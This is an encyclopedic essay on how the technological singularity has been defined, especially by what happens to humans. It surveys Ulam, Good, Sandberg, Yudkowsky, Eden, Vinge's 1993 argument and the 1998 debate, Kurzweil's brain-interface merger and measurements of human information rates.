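# The technological singularity defined by what happens to humans: augmentation, replacement and the point of no return

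## The main definitions of the singularity and the place of humans in them

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s among mathematicians who were familiar with the first computers. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought it to a mass readership.

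Most definitions of the singularity are based on a change in machines or in the pace of progress, such as a computer becoming more intelligent than its makers or AI beginning to improve itself. A smaller group is based on a change in people. Under these definitions, the singularity arrives only when humans have become superhuman or other minds have taken their place, no matter what machines can already do. Writers often switch between the two kinds of definition without noticing, and the oldest texts already contain elements of both.

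### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, published in Ulam's obituary of him, *John von Neumann* (1958). They discussed the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of an approach to "some essential singularity" in the history of the human race, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

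That one sentence is all there is. Ulam put no quotation marks round it, though he used them for von Neumann's remark just before, and he did not record which of the two men came up with the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline. It is thin evidence for what von Neumann believed. Still, the sentence contains no computers and no superhuman intelligence. It follows a worry of von Neumann's that people might stop valuing abstract science, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". What comes to an end is a way of human life. (Affairs are not people, of course. Politics and work could become unrecognisable while the human mind stayed exactly as it was.)

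Later retellings have cut even this mention of human life. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Nikola Danaylov, 2012) presents the sentence as von Neumann's own words and replaces the mention with an ellipsis, which leaves technology as the only thing that changes.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity can also design better machines than people can, and those machines can design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in which human intelligence would be "left far behind", and he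 concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations omit his condition that the machine must be docile enough to explain how people can control it, which Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

In this passage, humans are the standard that the machine has to beat, inventors with nothing left to invent, and the machine's nervous controllers. But the definition does not require humans to change.

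Good (1962) had earlier reasoned, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching the level of a human baby would then take a good deal more money, and reaching that of the baby Newton only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, however, the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". Good thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, and allowed that any ceiling might last only until the bred geniuses worked on it. The feedback loop he is famous for could therefore run through people as well as machines.

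### Nine meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg complained that the term had picked up an "unfortunately large number of meanings" and listed nine. The table keeps his order and adds a column on humans. Superintelligence here means superhuman intelligence, and posthumans are beings whose abilities exceed what any unmodified human can reach.

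| Meaning | What happens | Where humans come in |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, along with the economy | Only through linked social change |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Not mentioned |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Not mentioned |
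| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces smarter-than-human intelligence | As the yardstick |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | As the observers |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation take over, for example when posthumans or AIs succeed humanity | As the thing that changes |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Not mentioned |
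| Inflexion point | Growth along an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts to slow | Not mentioned |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time | Not mentioned |

Humans have a definite role in three of the nine definitions, and the phase transition is the only one in which anything happens to them. The succession of humanity is only one of several examples of that transition. The phase transition is also not among the three major groupings Sandberg counted in the literature, which are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

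This tilt comes partly from Sandberg's purpose. He wanted models of growth, which is much easier to model than a change in human nature. His list is sorted by mechanism, which hides what each writer thought the mechanism would do to people. For instance, he filed Kurzweil under accelerating change, yet Kurzweil (2006), writing in the magazine *The Futurist*, expected human existence to be "irreversibly altered". Sandberg warned that many writers, including Vinge, combine meanings, and that the combined elements need not occur together.

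In one of his models, humans serve only as a fixed benchmark. Human intelligence is a constant, X, while machine intelligence starts very low and grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, overtaking humans at time t = (X − a)/b. People notice differences in intelligence mainly around their own level, so this steady growth looks to them like a sudden leap. The result depends heavily on the assumption that humans do not improve. If they improve at a steady rate c, the crossing moves to t = (X − a)/(b − c), and it never happens if c is at least as large as b.

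### Three schools that conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, divided singularity talk more coarsely, into three schools, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change leads to faster change. It argues that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have already lived through. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive.

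Vinge represents the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, but technology will soon improve on them through AI or brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer. The future will then differ in kind from the present. The school's strong claim adds that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as they would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. On this view, the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable.

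Good and Yudkowsky belong to the Intelligence Explosion school, which holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecast of the year 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the Event Horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, on which progress after that point would outpace the old curve. The Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion are also hard to reconcile, because the claim that intelligence will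 climb steeply to its physical limits is a prediction about a supposedly unpredictable future. Absolute unpredictability looks the weakest of the three strong claims, because a spectator who has no idea what Deep Blue will play next can still make a sensible bet on who will win.

Yudkowsky complained about the three schools being mixed into "Singularity paste". His complaint applies to anyone who combines a date from the first school, incomprehensibility from the second and speed from the third.

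People have a bigger part here than in most of Sandberg's list. Yudkowsky illustrates the loop with people who have brain–computer interfaces and would probably use their added intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. He also argues that a thesis needs premises and conclusions, not just a definition. If someone defines the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, nothing of interest follows. Anyone who defines it by a change in people likewise has to give reasons to expect that change and say what would follow from it.

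### Two opposite scenarios

A group around the computer scientist Amnon Eden looked more systematically for common ground. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012), the opening chapter of a collection of essays and rebuttals, described the singularity as something that may radically change civilisation and "perhaps even human nature itself". The group found that accounts differed on almost everything basic, including whether machines or posthumans would emerge, whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether there had been others before it. All the accounts shared two notions, acceleration and discontinuity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) added a third, superintelligence, which the earlier chapter had taken as implied.

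Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, but writers choose very different quantities, such as computations per second per dollar, total economic output, or the density of energy flow through a system. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. The analogy is to a black hole's event horizon, a boundary that nobody outside can see past and from which nothing returns. Eden uses superintelligence to mean minds so far beyond human ones that IQ scores become meaningless.

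Eden claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of the century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, but the word "careful" leaves room to exclude accounts that don't fit. The 2012 chapter also used acceleration and discontinuity to decide whether a manuscript was about the singularity, so the essays could be expected to share them. Sandberg's straight-line model has no acceleration. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the critics in the collection, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but denied the discontinuity, because he thought the step would matter no more than earlier ones on a cosmic scale. The three components describe the main body of the literature well enough, but that doesn't prove that it has a single subject.

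Eden's second finding, that the accounts describe two different scenarios, also counts against a single subject. In one, artificial minds reach the human level and go far past it, and may become one of the gravest threats that humanity has faced. In the other, human biology merges with technology to produce superintelligent posthumans who no longer suffer from disease, ageing or hunger. Eden called the two diametrically opposed, and argued that confusing them had obscured the debate and helped to undermine its legitimacy. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski noticed the same ambiguity in a 2013 review of the collection on the Singularity Hypothesis blog, with some contributors expecting explosive AI and others expecting people to turn into posthuman cyborgs.

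The scenarios don't exclude each other. Eden described them as runners in a race, and summed this up with a question from the philosopher David Pearce: "Will our successors be our descendants?"

Neither the AI scenario nor the posthuman scenario is good or bad by definition, although the literature habitually treats the first as bad and the second as good. Eden warned that a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent to ordinary humans whether it was artificial or posthuman. The two scenarios differ in where the new minds come from, not in whether those minds are biological. Eden and colleagues class "uploads", minds copied from a human brain into a computer, as posthuman.

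### Machine-centred and human-centred definitions

A definition of the singularity states what would count as one, whereas a scenario predicts what will happen. Most definitions can be sorted by whether they allow the singularity to occur while every human being stays as they are now.

A definition is machine-centred if a fact about machines or about progress is enough to meet it. For example, *The Singularity* (2012), an introduction on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, defines the singularity as the point at which people create machines of greater-than-human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, treats "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's intelligence explosion.

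Under a human-centred definition, the singularity has not happened until humans have changed or something has succeeded them. The plainest example comes from James Martin, a technology writer who founded the Oxford Martin School.

Danaylov quotes Martin, who defines the singularity as "a break in human evolution" that the "staggering speed" of technological evolution will cause. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to end the human era, and Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology, so both also define the singularity at least partly by what happens to humans.

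Some definitions describe a relation between people and machines. The philosopher Thorstad, a critic of the whole hypothesis, defines the singularity as a discontinuity after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". The prediction-horizon definition is similar, since it concerns what present-day humans can foresee. Both definitions make sense only in relation to humans, but they do not require any human to change, so they count as machine-centred.

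An imagined case shows the difference. Suppose AI systems have surpassed the most capable humans at everything. They design their own successors and make discoveries that no person can follow, but otherwise they leave people alone. Nobody has an implant or an edited genome. People are content and live for about eighty years. They fall in love, argue at council meetings, and still decide their common affairs by voting.

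In this world, Good's intelligence explosion has happened, and the singularity is past by the definition in Philosophical Disquisitions. By Martin's definition it has not begun, because human evolution shows no break. Ulam's wording also suggests that it has not begun, since human affairs continue much as before. Eden's three components do not clearly settle the question. There is superintelligence, and there may well be acceleration, but it is hard to say whether history has reached a turning point when people themselves have not changed.

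The detail about the votes matters because, if the machines made the decisions, a defender of a human-centred definition could reply that other minds had replaced humans in the role that counts, even though human brains and bodies had not changed. One might also object that the case is unstable, since people living alongside such machines would not stay as they are for long. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what would follow machine superintelligence, and it needs its own argument.

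Good's scenario of bred geniuses is the opposite case. People become superhuman while machines cannot get past a limit on their abilities, so the scenario could meet a human-centred definition of the singularity but would not meet a machine-centred one.

### What a human-centred definition has to settle

Martin's phrase is attractive but too short to test. A usable definition would have to specify the trigger, the route, the change in the person, the threshold and the date.

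The trigger is what causes the break. Martin named the speed of technology, and Vinge named superhuman intelligence. People might remake themselves without any superhuman intelligence, so the two triggers need not occur together. ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* presents the historian Yuval Harari's view that *Homo sapiens* will become extinct within the next century through human choice rather than machine intelligence. That would clearly be a break in human evolution, but whether it would be a technological singularity depends on which trigger the definition requires.

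The route to the singularity may be augmentation, in which existing people gain new abilities through tools, implants or biology, or replacement, in which other minds take over what humans did and decided. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage that Danaylov reproduces, thought that the same future could be seen as either. Depending on the point of view, humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new".

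Vague wording is most harmful when a definition describes how people will change. Farming and writing both irreversibly changed human life, so Kurzweil's phrase about an irreversible transformation does not by itself identify anything new. A definition has to specify what becomes different, whether that is intelligence, lifespan, the body, or what people want and value, and explain why this change counts as a break when earlier ones did not.

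The threshold is how much change is enough and how many people it must affect. One enhanced volunteer in a laboratory would be a superhuman human, but few would call that a break in the evolution of the species. A small enhanced elite among billions of unmodified people is harder to classify, and a definition that mentions only "humans" does not settle whether it would count.

A definition of the singularity doesn't strictly need a date, but a prediction that it will happen can't be proved wrong without one. Good guessed 1978 for his intelligence explosion. If the singularity is defined by what happens to humans, the date also depends on which threshold is used, because the first superhuman person and the last unenhanced one could live generations apart.

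## Vinge's definition: superhuman intelligence ends the human era

In Vinge's definition, the singularity comes when technology produces intelligence greater than any human's, whether in a machine or an augmented person. He had more trouble saying what would then happen to humans.

Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University as well as a novelist, and his first piece on the subject presented it partly as a problem for fiction. The piece appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces a passage from it in its entry *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead already needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the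 world to stay intelligible. The only effect on people that this version describes is that they no longer understand the world.

In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, Vinge gave as his reason that once a machine reached human level, "the creative impetus would not be from us". He thought von Neumann had meant something slightly different, progress too advanced for anyone to follow. For Vinge, the fundamental point was that technology creates something smarter than a human.

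### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, ten years after the *Omni* piece. He told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that.

Vinge based his claim that superhuman intelligence would end the human era on a comparison of speeds. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries things out on living bodies. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that minds able to run these mental trials even faster would open an age as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. They could also improve intelligence itself, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge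 credited Good with this feedback loop but thought he had not pursued its disturbing implication, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's human era ends when humans no longer lead, even if they survive. Vinge listed extinction as one possibility and wrote more generally of humankind passing from centre stage. In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) argued that the new minds should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. In the imagined world where AI systems design their successors while contented, unmodified people go on voting, the human era is arguably over because the AI systems make the discoveries.

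Vinge insisted that fast progress alone would not amount to a singularity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He took this picture from the biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast a golden age in which progress stops. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge also argued that nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because the design problems would become too complex and progress would level off.

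Elsewhere in the 1993 paper, however, Vinge called the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway, for example if someone built one superhuman mind and it never managed to build a better one. In his 1998 replies, Vinge reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for a few more years, and its existence would lead to progress that is "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Neither point includes a runaway or the end of the human era, which suggests that superhuman intelligence mattered more to him than the runaway.

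### Four routes, two of them through people

Vinge saw four ways in which a superhuman mind might come about:

- Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks may wake up together with their users.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology may find ways to improve the human intellect.

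People have to build the awakened computer, but it doesn't require altering any human mind. With intimate computer interfaces and biological enhancement, the first superhuman is an altered human being. The network combines machines and people, since its users are part of what wakes up, yet each of them might be no cleverer than before. Vinge thought that the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, was already preventing computer systems from collapsing under their own complexity. The human share of such a network may not last, though, because there are only a few billion people to connect, as Vinge pointed out in 2010, and the machines have far more room to grow.

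He called the human side of this work intelligence amplification, and expected it to be much easier than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as some increase over natural intelligence, and reckoned in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He evidently did not think that such a person had brought on the singularity, but he never said how much more amplification it would take. The threshold is also unclear for networks. Vinge (2005) described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and if that is enough, the network route produced superhuman intelligence long ago.

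Any one of the four routes would satisfy the definition, which requires only that superhuman intelligence exist somewhere. Vinge treated their number as a reason for confidence. If each route had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) if the four were independent, but only 30% if they all succeeded or failed together. They are not independent, because the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, as Vinge said. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with notes he had added in 2003, Vinge (2013) said that biology does too, indirectly. In the same notes he named what he considered the strongest objection, that people may get the raw computing power and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. That failure would rule out the awakened computer and probably the network, but it would less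 clearly stop someone from improving a brain that already works.

In any case, the confidence doesn't apply to a human-centred definition, because success with computers alone would bring about Vinge's singularity whether or not any person ever changes.

Vinge's later definition allows for both possibilities. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he defined the singularity by creatures that people "create (or become)" and that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He used the same words in 2010. The phrase "or become" includes augmented humans, whom the 1983 piece had left out, but the definition doesn't require anyone to be augmented. It is also stricter, because surpassing humans in "every" dimension takes more than greater-than-human intelligence. A mind that beat all humans at mathematics but not at writing novels would fail. By 2010, Vinge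 was complaining that enthusiasts had spent twenty years concentrating on "human-centered possibilities" such as amplification and uploading, which he saw as only part of what was coming. His list of routes no longer had a separate entry for biology, and he had added what he called Digital Gaia, a world with networked sensors and processors in almost every object.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

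Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs at high speed, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a sped-up human one. He found it hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like.

Vinge's example of the weak kind is a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people around it. It would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one outside day, and 80 years of thinking, a human lifetime, in 42 minutes. He guessed that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after tens of thousands of years of thought.

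Impressive as this is, he did not think it was the important difference. Imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. At the same million-fold rate it would live through a thousand years in under nine hours, and Vinge doubted that all this doggy experience would add up to a single human insight. If someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first and then sped it up, he allowed, the result might be different. (The magazine version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), leaves that remark out, which is a pity, because it shows that he was thinking about the structure of the mind.)

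The comparison with dogs is less decisive than it looks, because human thought, unlike a dog's, accumulates. People with much the same brains got from the age of Homer to the computer in about 2,700 years. But a great many people did that work together, and they tested their ideas against the world. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who debated Vinge in 1998, similarly argued that fast minds would still have to wait for their experiments to finish and for slower people to cooperate. He expected millions of these minds to bring swift improvements but no radical break. He also saw no reason why strong superhumanity should follow easily from the weak kind, since humans already had human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists had not yet raised it.

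For a definition based on what happens to people, the distinction between a faster mind and strong superhumanity matters more than Vinge suggested. A person whose mind ran on a computer at high speed would look superhuman to everyone else, but only strong superhumanity changes what a person is like. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge granted that people with faster minds would not become much greater within themselves, since even immortality would leave them within the limits of their original design.

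### The end of the separate self

Vinge expected strong superhumanity to change, above all, the boundary between one mind and another. People have to put their thoughts into words to share them, and words carry very little information per second, so each person does nearly all of their thinking alone. Vinge expected strongly superhuman beings to communicate at variable bandwidths, including ones far higher than speech or writing allows. If two minds exchanged as much information as the parts of a single mind do, it would be hard to say where one ended and the other began. He suggested that there might one day be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

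Copying and merging minds would loosen the boundary further. Vinge asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when a self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. In an essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, he offered two existing models. Bacteria pass genes to one another across an immense range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and break up, and what their people know usually survives. He imagined that posthuman minds might similarly combine into a very large one to solve an extremely complex problem, then split into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for other work.

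He found this both wonderful and frightening, and he thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit it badly, because they assume isolated minds that do not change. Vinge still believed that much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, need never be lost. (Whether the being that keeps someone's memories is still that person is a separate question.)

It is also the most speculative part of his account. Superhuman intelligence does not require minds to merge. A superhuman computer could be solitary, and people with improved genes would presumably still talk to one another in sentences. Vinge was extrapolating from networked computers, where programs routinely copy themselves and share work. In 1998 he apologised for leaning on "analogies with distributed systems".

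### Becoming "their own successors"

Vinge thought that if people could choose their singularity, the best outcome would be for humans to become "their own successors". Injustices would still occur, but the new beings' knowledge of their human origins would temper their behaviour. People who chose to remain unaltered could hope for kind treatment, and perhaps for the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

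Vinge had hoped that amplification would prove to be the clearly safer path, since it lets people take part, but he concluded that he could not say it was. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a creature designed from scratch might be more benign than one that had grown out of "fang and talon". Vinge later credited his friend Mike Gannis with a good version of this argument. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

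The evolutionary argument supports less than it seems to. A mind without human aggression would also lack human sympathy unless its designers managed to add some, and the argument relies heavily on the word "might". But it is enough to show that we can't assume a superhuman is safe just because it used to be human.

Over time, Vinge put more weight on how fast amplification happens and how many people get it. In 2005, he argued that amplification could help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached, and could bring a very large number of thoughtful people into the decisions. Since nobody could effectively ban secret military work, he wanted governments and others to encourage public research, and as many people as possible to benefit. In 2010, he still thought that an abrupt, extreme form of amplification would not be especially safe, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded",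 but that a gradual form was possible. He doubted that biological life could compete for long, writing that in this context it "doesn't have legs".

### The 1998 debate: could humans understand posthumans?

In 1983, Vinge compared the prediction horizon to the centre of a black hole. He stated the idea most strongly in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University excerpts in a record of his predictions. He said it is called the "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

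The economist Robin Hanson thought that discussions of the idea were too unfocused for anyone to test it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list. Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever reach human level, but he noticed that this group most often criticized the idea of unknowability.

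Hanson disputed the analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to goldfish. It assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that none can understand those more than a step or so above it. But a goldfish fails to understand people, he argued, because it seems unable to understand anything abstract. Humans have general language, abstract thought and several sciences of the mind, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of much more capable minds. A group can also understand things that are too complex for one person. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people look, as it always has, rather than unknowable beyond a definite point.

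Hal Finney, a programmer, argued from much lower creatures. He said that insects understand nothing but have working models of the world that include humans. A butterfly that flees from large animals is usefully predicting what people with nets will do, and lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humanity. So even if posthumans are as far above people as people are above insects, people may be able to predict the few things that matter to them. The argument is ingenious, but it proves less than Finney needed, because the butterfly's model doesn't include pesticides or a plan to build a car park on its meadow.

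Other critics asked what "unknowable" meant. The physicist Michael Nielsen took it to mean "unpredictable" and objected that people can judge some outcomes likelier than others without being certain of any, a point similar to the one about betting on Deep Blue. Physics and computer science also set limits on any mind. A superintelligence almost certainly cannot send signals faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that there are problems no ordinary or quantum computer can solve efficiently. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future social and political institutions, which are what most people are curious about.

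The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge seemed to combine: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. Bostrom thought that whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity was a purely verbal question, but one worth settling. He also warned that total unpredictability would remove any reason to steer events, since nobody could know which way to push. But he thought a good deal was predictable. People will build the first superintelligences, or become them, so they can influence what those minds value, and very powerful minds will tend to make the world match their values. Someone who knew those values could then predict roughly where things were heading, even without being able to imagine living there. This forecast depends on people giving the superintelligences the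 values they intend, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent that.

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He still found the mild form of his claim very credible, namely that progress in a superhuman world would be different in quality and harder to know than in the past. He even described a more "level-headed" superhuman that people could fairly easily imagine. A self-aware decision-maker not much deeper than a human would be at the top, and an enormous society of simpler processes outside its consciousness would sift information and pass up the results. From the outside, the creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. This is hard to reconcile with selves that merge and divide, because the decision-maker might feel much as people do now. Vinge had warned at the outset that his scenarios were not consistent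 with one another.

Vinge later abandoned this concession, at least in his choice of words. In 2005 he still spoke of a future "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before, but two years later he told an audience that events after the singularity were as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

### The definition without the horizon

Most of Vinge's definition still holds if humans can partly understand posthumans. Superhuman intelligence would still be the trigger, whether or not anyone could follow its reasoning. But the comparison to a black hole would fail, and the horizon could no longer serve as a test, because understanding is a matter of degree. Much of modern physics, for example, would already have baffled an educated person of 1800.

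Michael Lorrey, another member of the email list, argued that people whose intelligence grew as they approached the singularity would see further ahead, so it would keep receding. Vinge agreed that the event would look more like an ordinary horizon to a person who becomes greater than human. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because he doubted that the people who went through it would still be the same selves. But if a singularity is defined by being unforeseeable, it would happen to the people who stay behind and might not happen to those who change, which is nearly the reverse of what a human-centred definition is meant to capture.

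The end of the human era does not follow from the trigger. Vinge inferred it by analogy with the rise of humans among the animals, which he still treated as the closest precedent in *Signs of the Singularity*, a 2008 essay that Gizmodo excerpts. By 2010, he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion might be a better match. In that period, about half a billion years ago, many new kinds of complex animals filled the seas at once, whereas the rise of humans put a single species on top. Vinge now listed what would happen to ordinary humans among the open questions.

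Nielsen had already questioned the older analogy in 1998. He argued that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything (Richard Feynman never stood for president) and might settle in a niche humans don't use, much as humans and bacteria can each claim to dominate the Earth. Vinge found coexistence plausible, but worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might get stuck in humanity's part of the world. If Nielsen was right, both of Vinge's points from 1998 could come true while people continued to run their own affairs. On that reading, the end of the human era is a prediction added to the definition, whereas a human-centred definition would have to require it.

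## Becoming superhuman through brain interfaces and biology

Ray Kurzweil, unlike Vinge, includes the change in people in his definition of the singularity. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes it as a future period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He meant that people's biological thinking would merge with their technology until no clear line remained between human and machine.

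Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is more definite. Publishers Weekly's review quotes his forecast that around 2045, a date he gets by extending trends in computing, people "aided by superhuman AI" will build brain–computer interfaces that "vastly expand our neocortices with layers of virtual neurons". The neocortex is the outer sheet of the brain, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Superhuman AI therefore comes before Kurzweil's singularity, which begins only after the AI has helped to enlarge human brains. By most machine-centred definitions, the singularity would already have happened by then.

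### How the merger is supposed to work

The process starts with reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out what its parts compute well enough to write software that does the same. In a 2012 book, Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex consists of some 300 million copies of one basic unit, a small group of neurons that learns to recognise a pattern. In his account, the units form a hierarchy: those at the bottom recognise the strokes of a letter, those further up recognise words, and those near the top recognise things like irony. If he is right, engineers could extend the neocortex without fully understanding it, because they would only need to add more units of a kind they knew how to build.

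Kurzweil's favoured device for connecting the added units to the brain is a robot small enough to travel through the capillaries, the finest blood vessels. According to *New Book*, a university blog's post on the 2024 book, he expects such robots to link the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to let people expand their intelligence "millions-fold". He thinks extra layers at the top of the hierarchy would matter more than extra speed, so he is promising what Vinge calls strong superhumanity. He credits language, art and science to the larger neocortex that human ancestors acquired. In his view, a neocortex that no longer had to fit inside a skull could make a similar leap.

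After that, the machine part outgrows the biological part. In 2005, Kurzweil assumed that the machine part would at least double in power every year while the brain stayed much as it is. If the machine part starts with a thousandth of the brain's power, it matches the brain after about ten years. After twenty, it is about a thousand times as powerful as the brain and does 99.9% of the combined computing.

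The sum is correct, but it counts computing power, which becomes part of someone's thought only if it is joined closely enough to the rest of their thinking. A person who rents a data centre can use far more computing power than their brain has, but nobody would call their mind 99.9% non-biological. The whole mechanism therefore depends on the quality of the link between brain and computer.

Kurzweil counts the result as human because he thinks the drive to go beyond their limits is what makes people human. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him still arguing that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers". This standard is very easy for a successor to meet, since even an ambitious machine with no human past would have the drive. It would also seem to exclude a contented person who wanted no improvements.

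### Ten bits per second

A link to the brain can carry only as much information as the person can produce or take in. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected nearly a century of measurements of these limits and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. They estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

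Their method is to ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and to ignore differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. A skilled typist manages 120 words per minute, or two words per second. At five characters per word, that is ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

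2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

A speaker at a comfortable lecturing pace of 160 words per minute produces about 13 bits per second by the same method.

Zheng and Meister argue that the mind is slow even when fingers and tongues aren't holding it back. Their example is a contest in which people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means acquiring about 65 bits. In one record solve, the competitor looked at the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement involved. Memory champions who study a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits per second.

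The figure of 10 bits per second is only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages, three times their figure for following a lecture in English. The higher figure is based on the information in the syllables, while the lower one is adjusted for how well people can guess what comes next.

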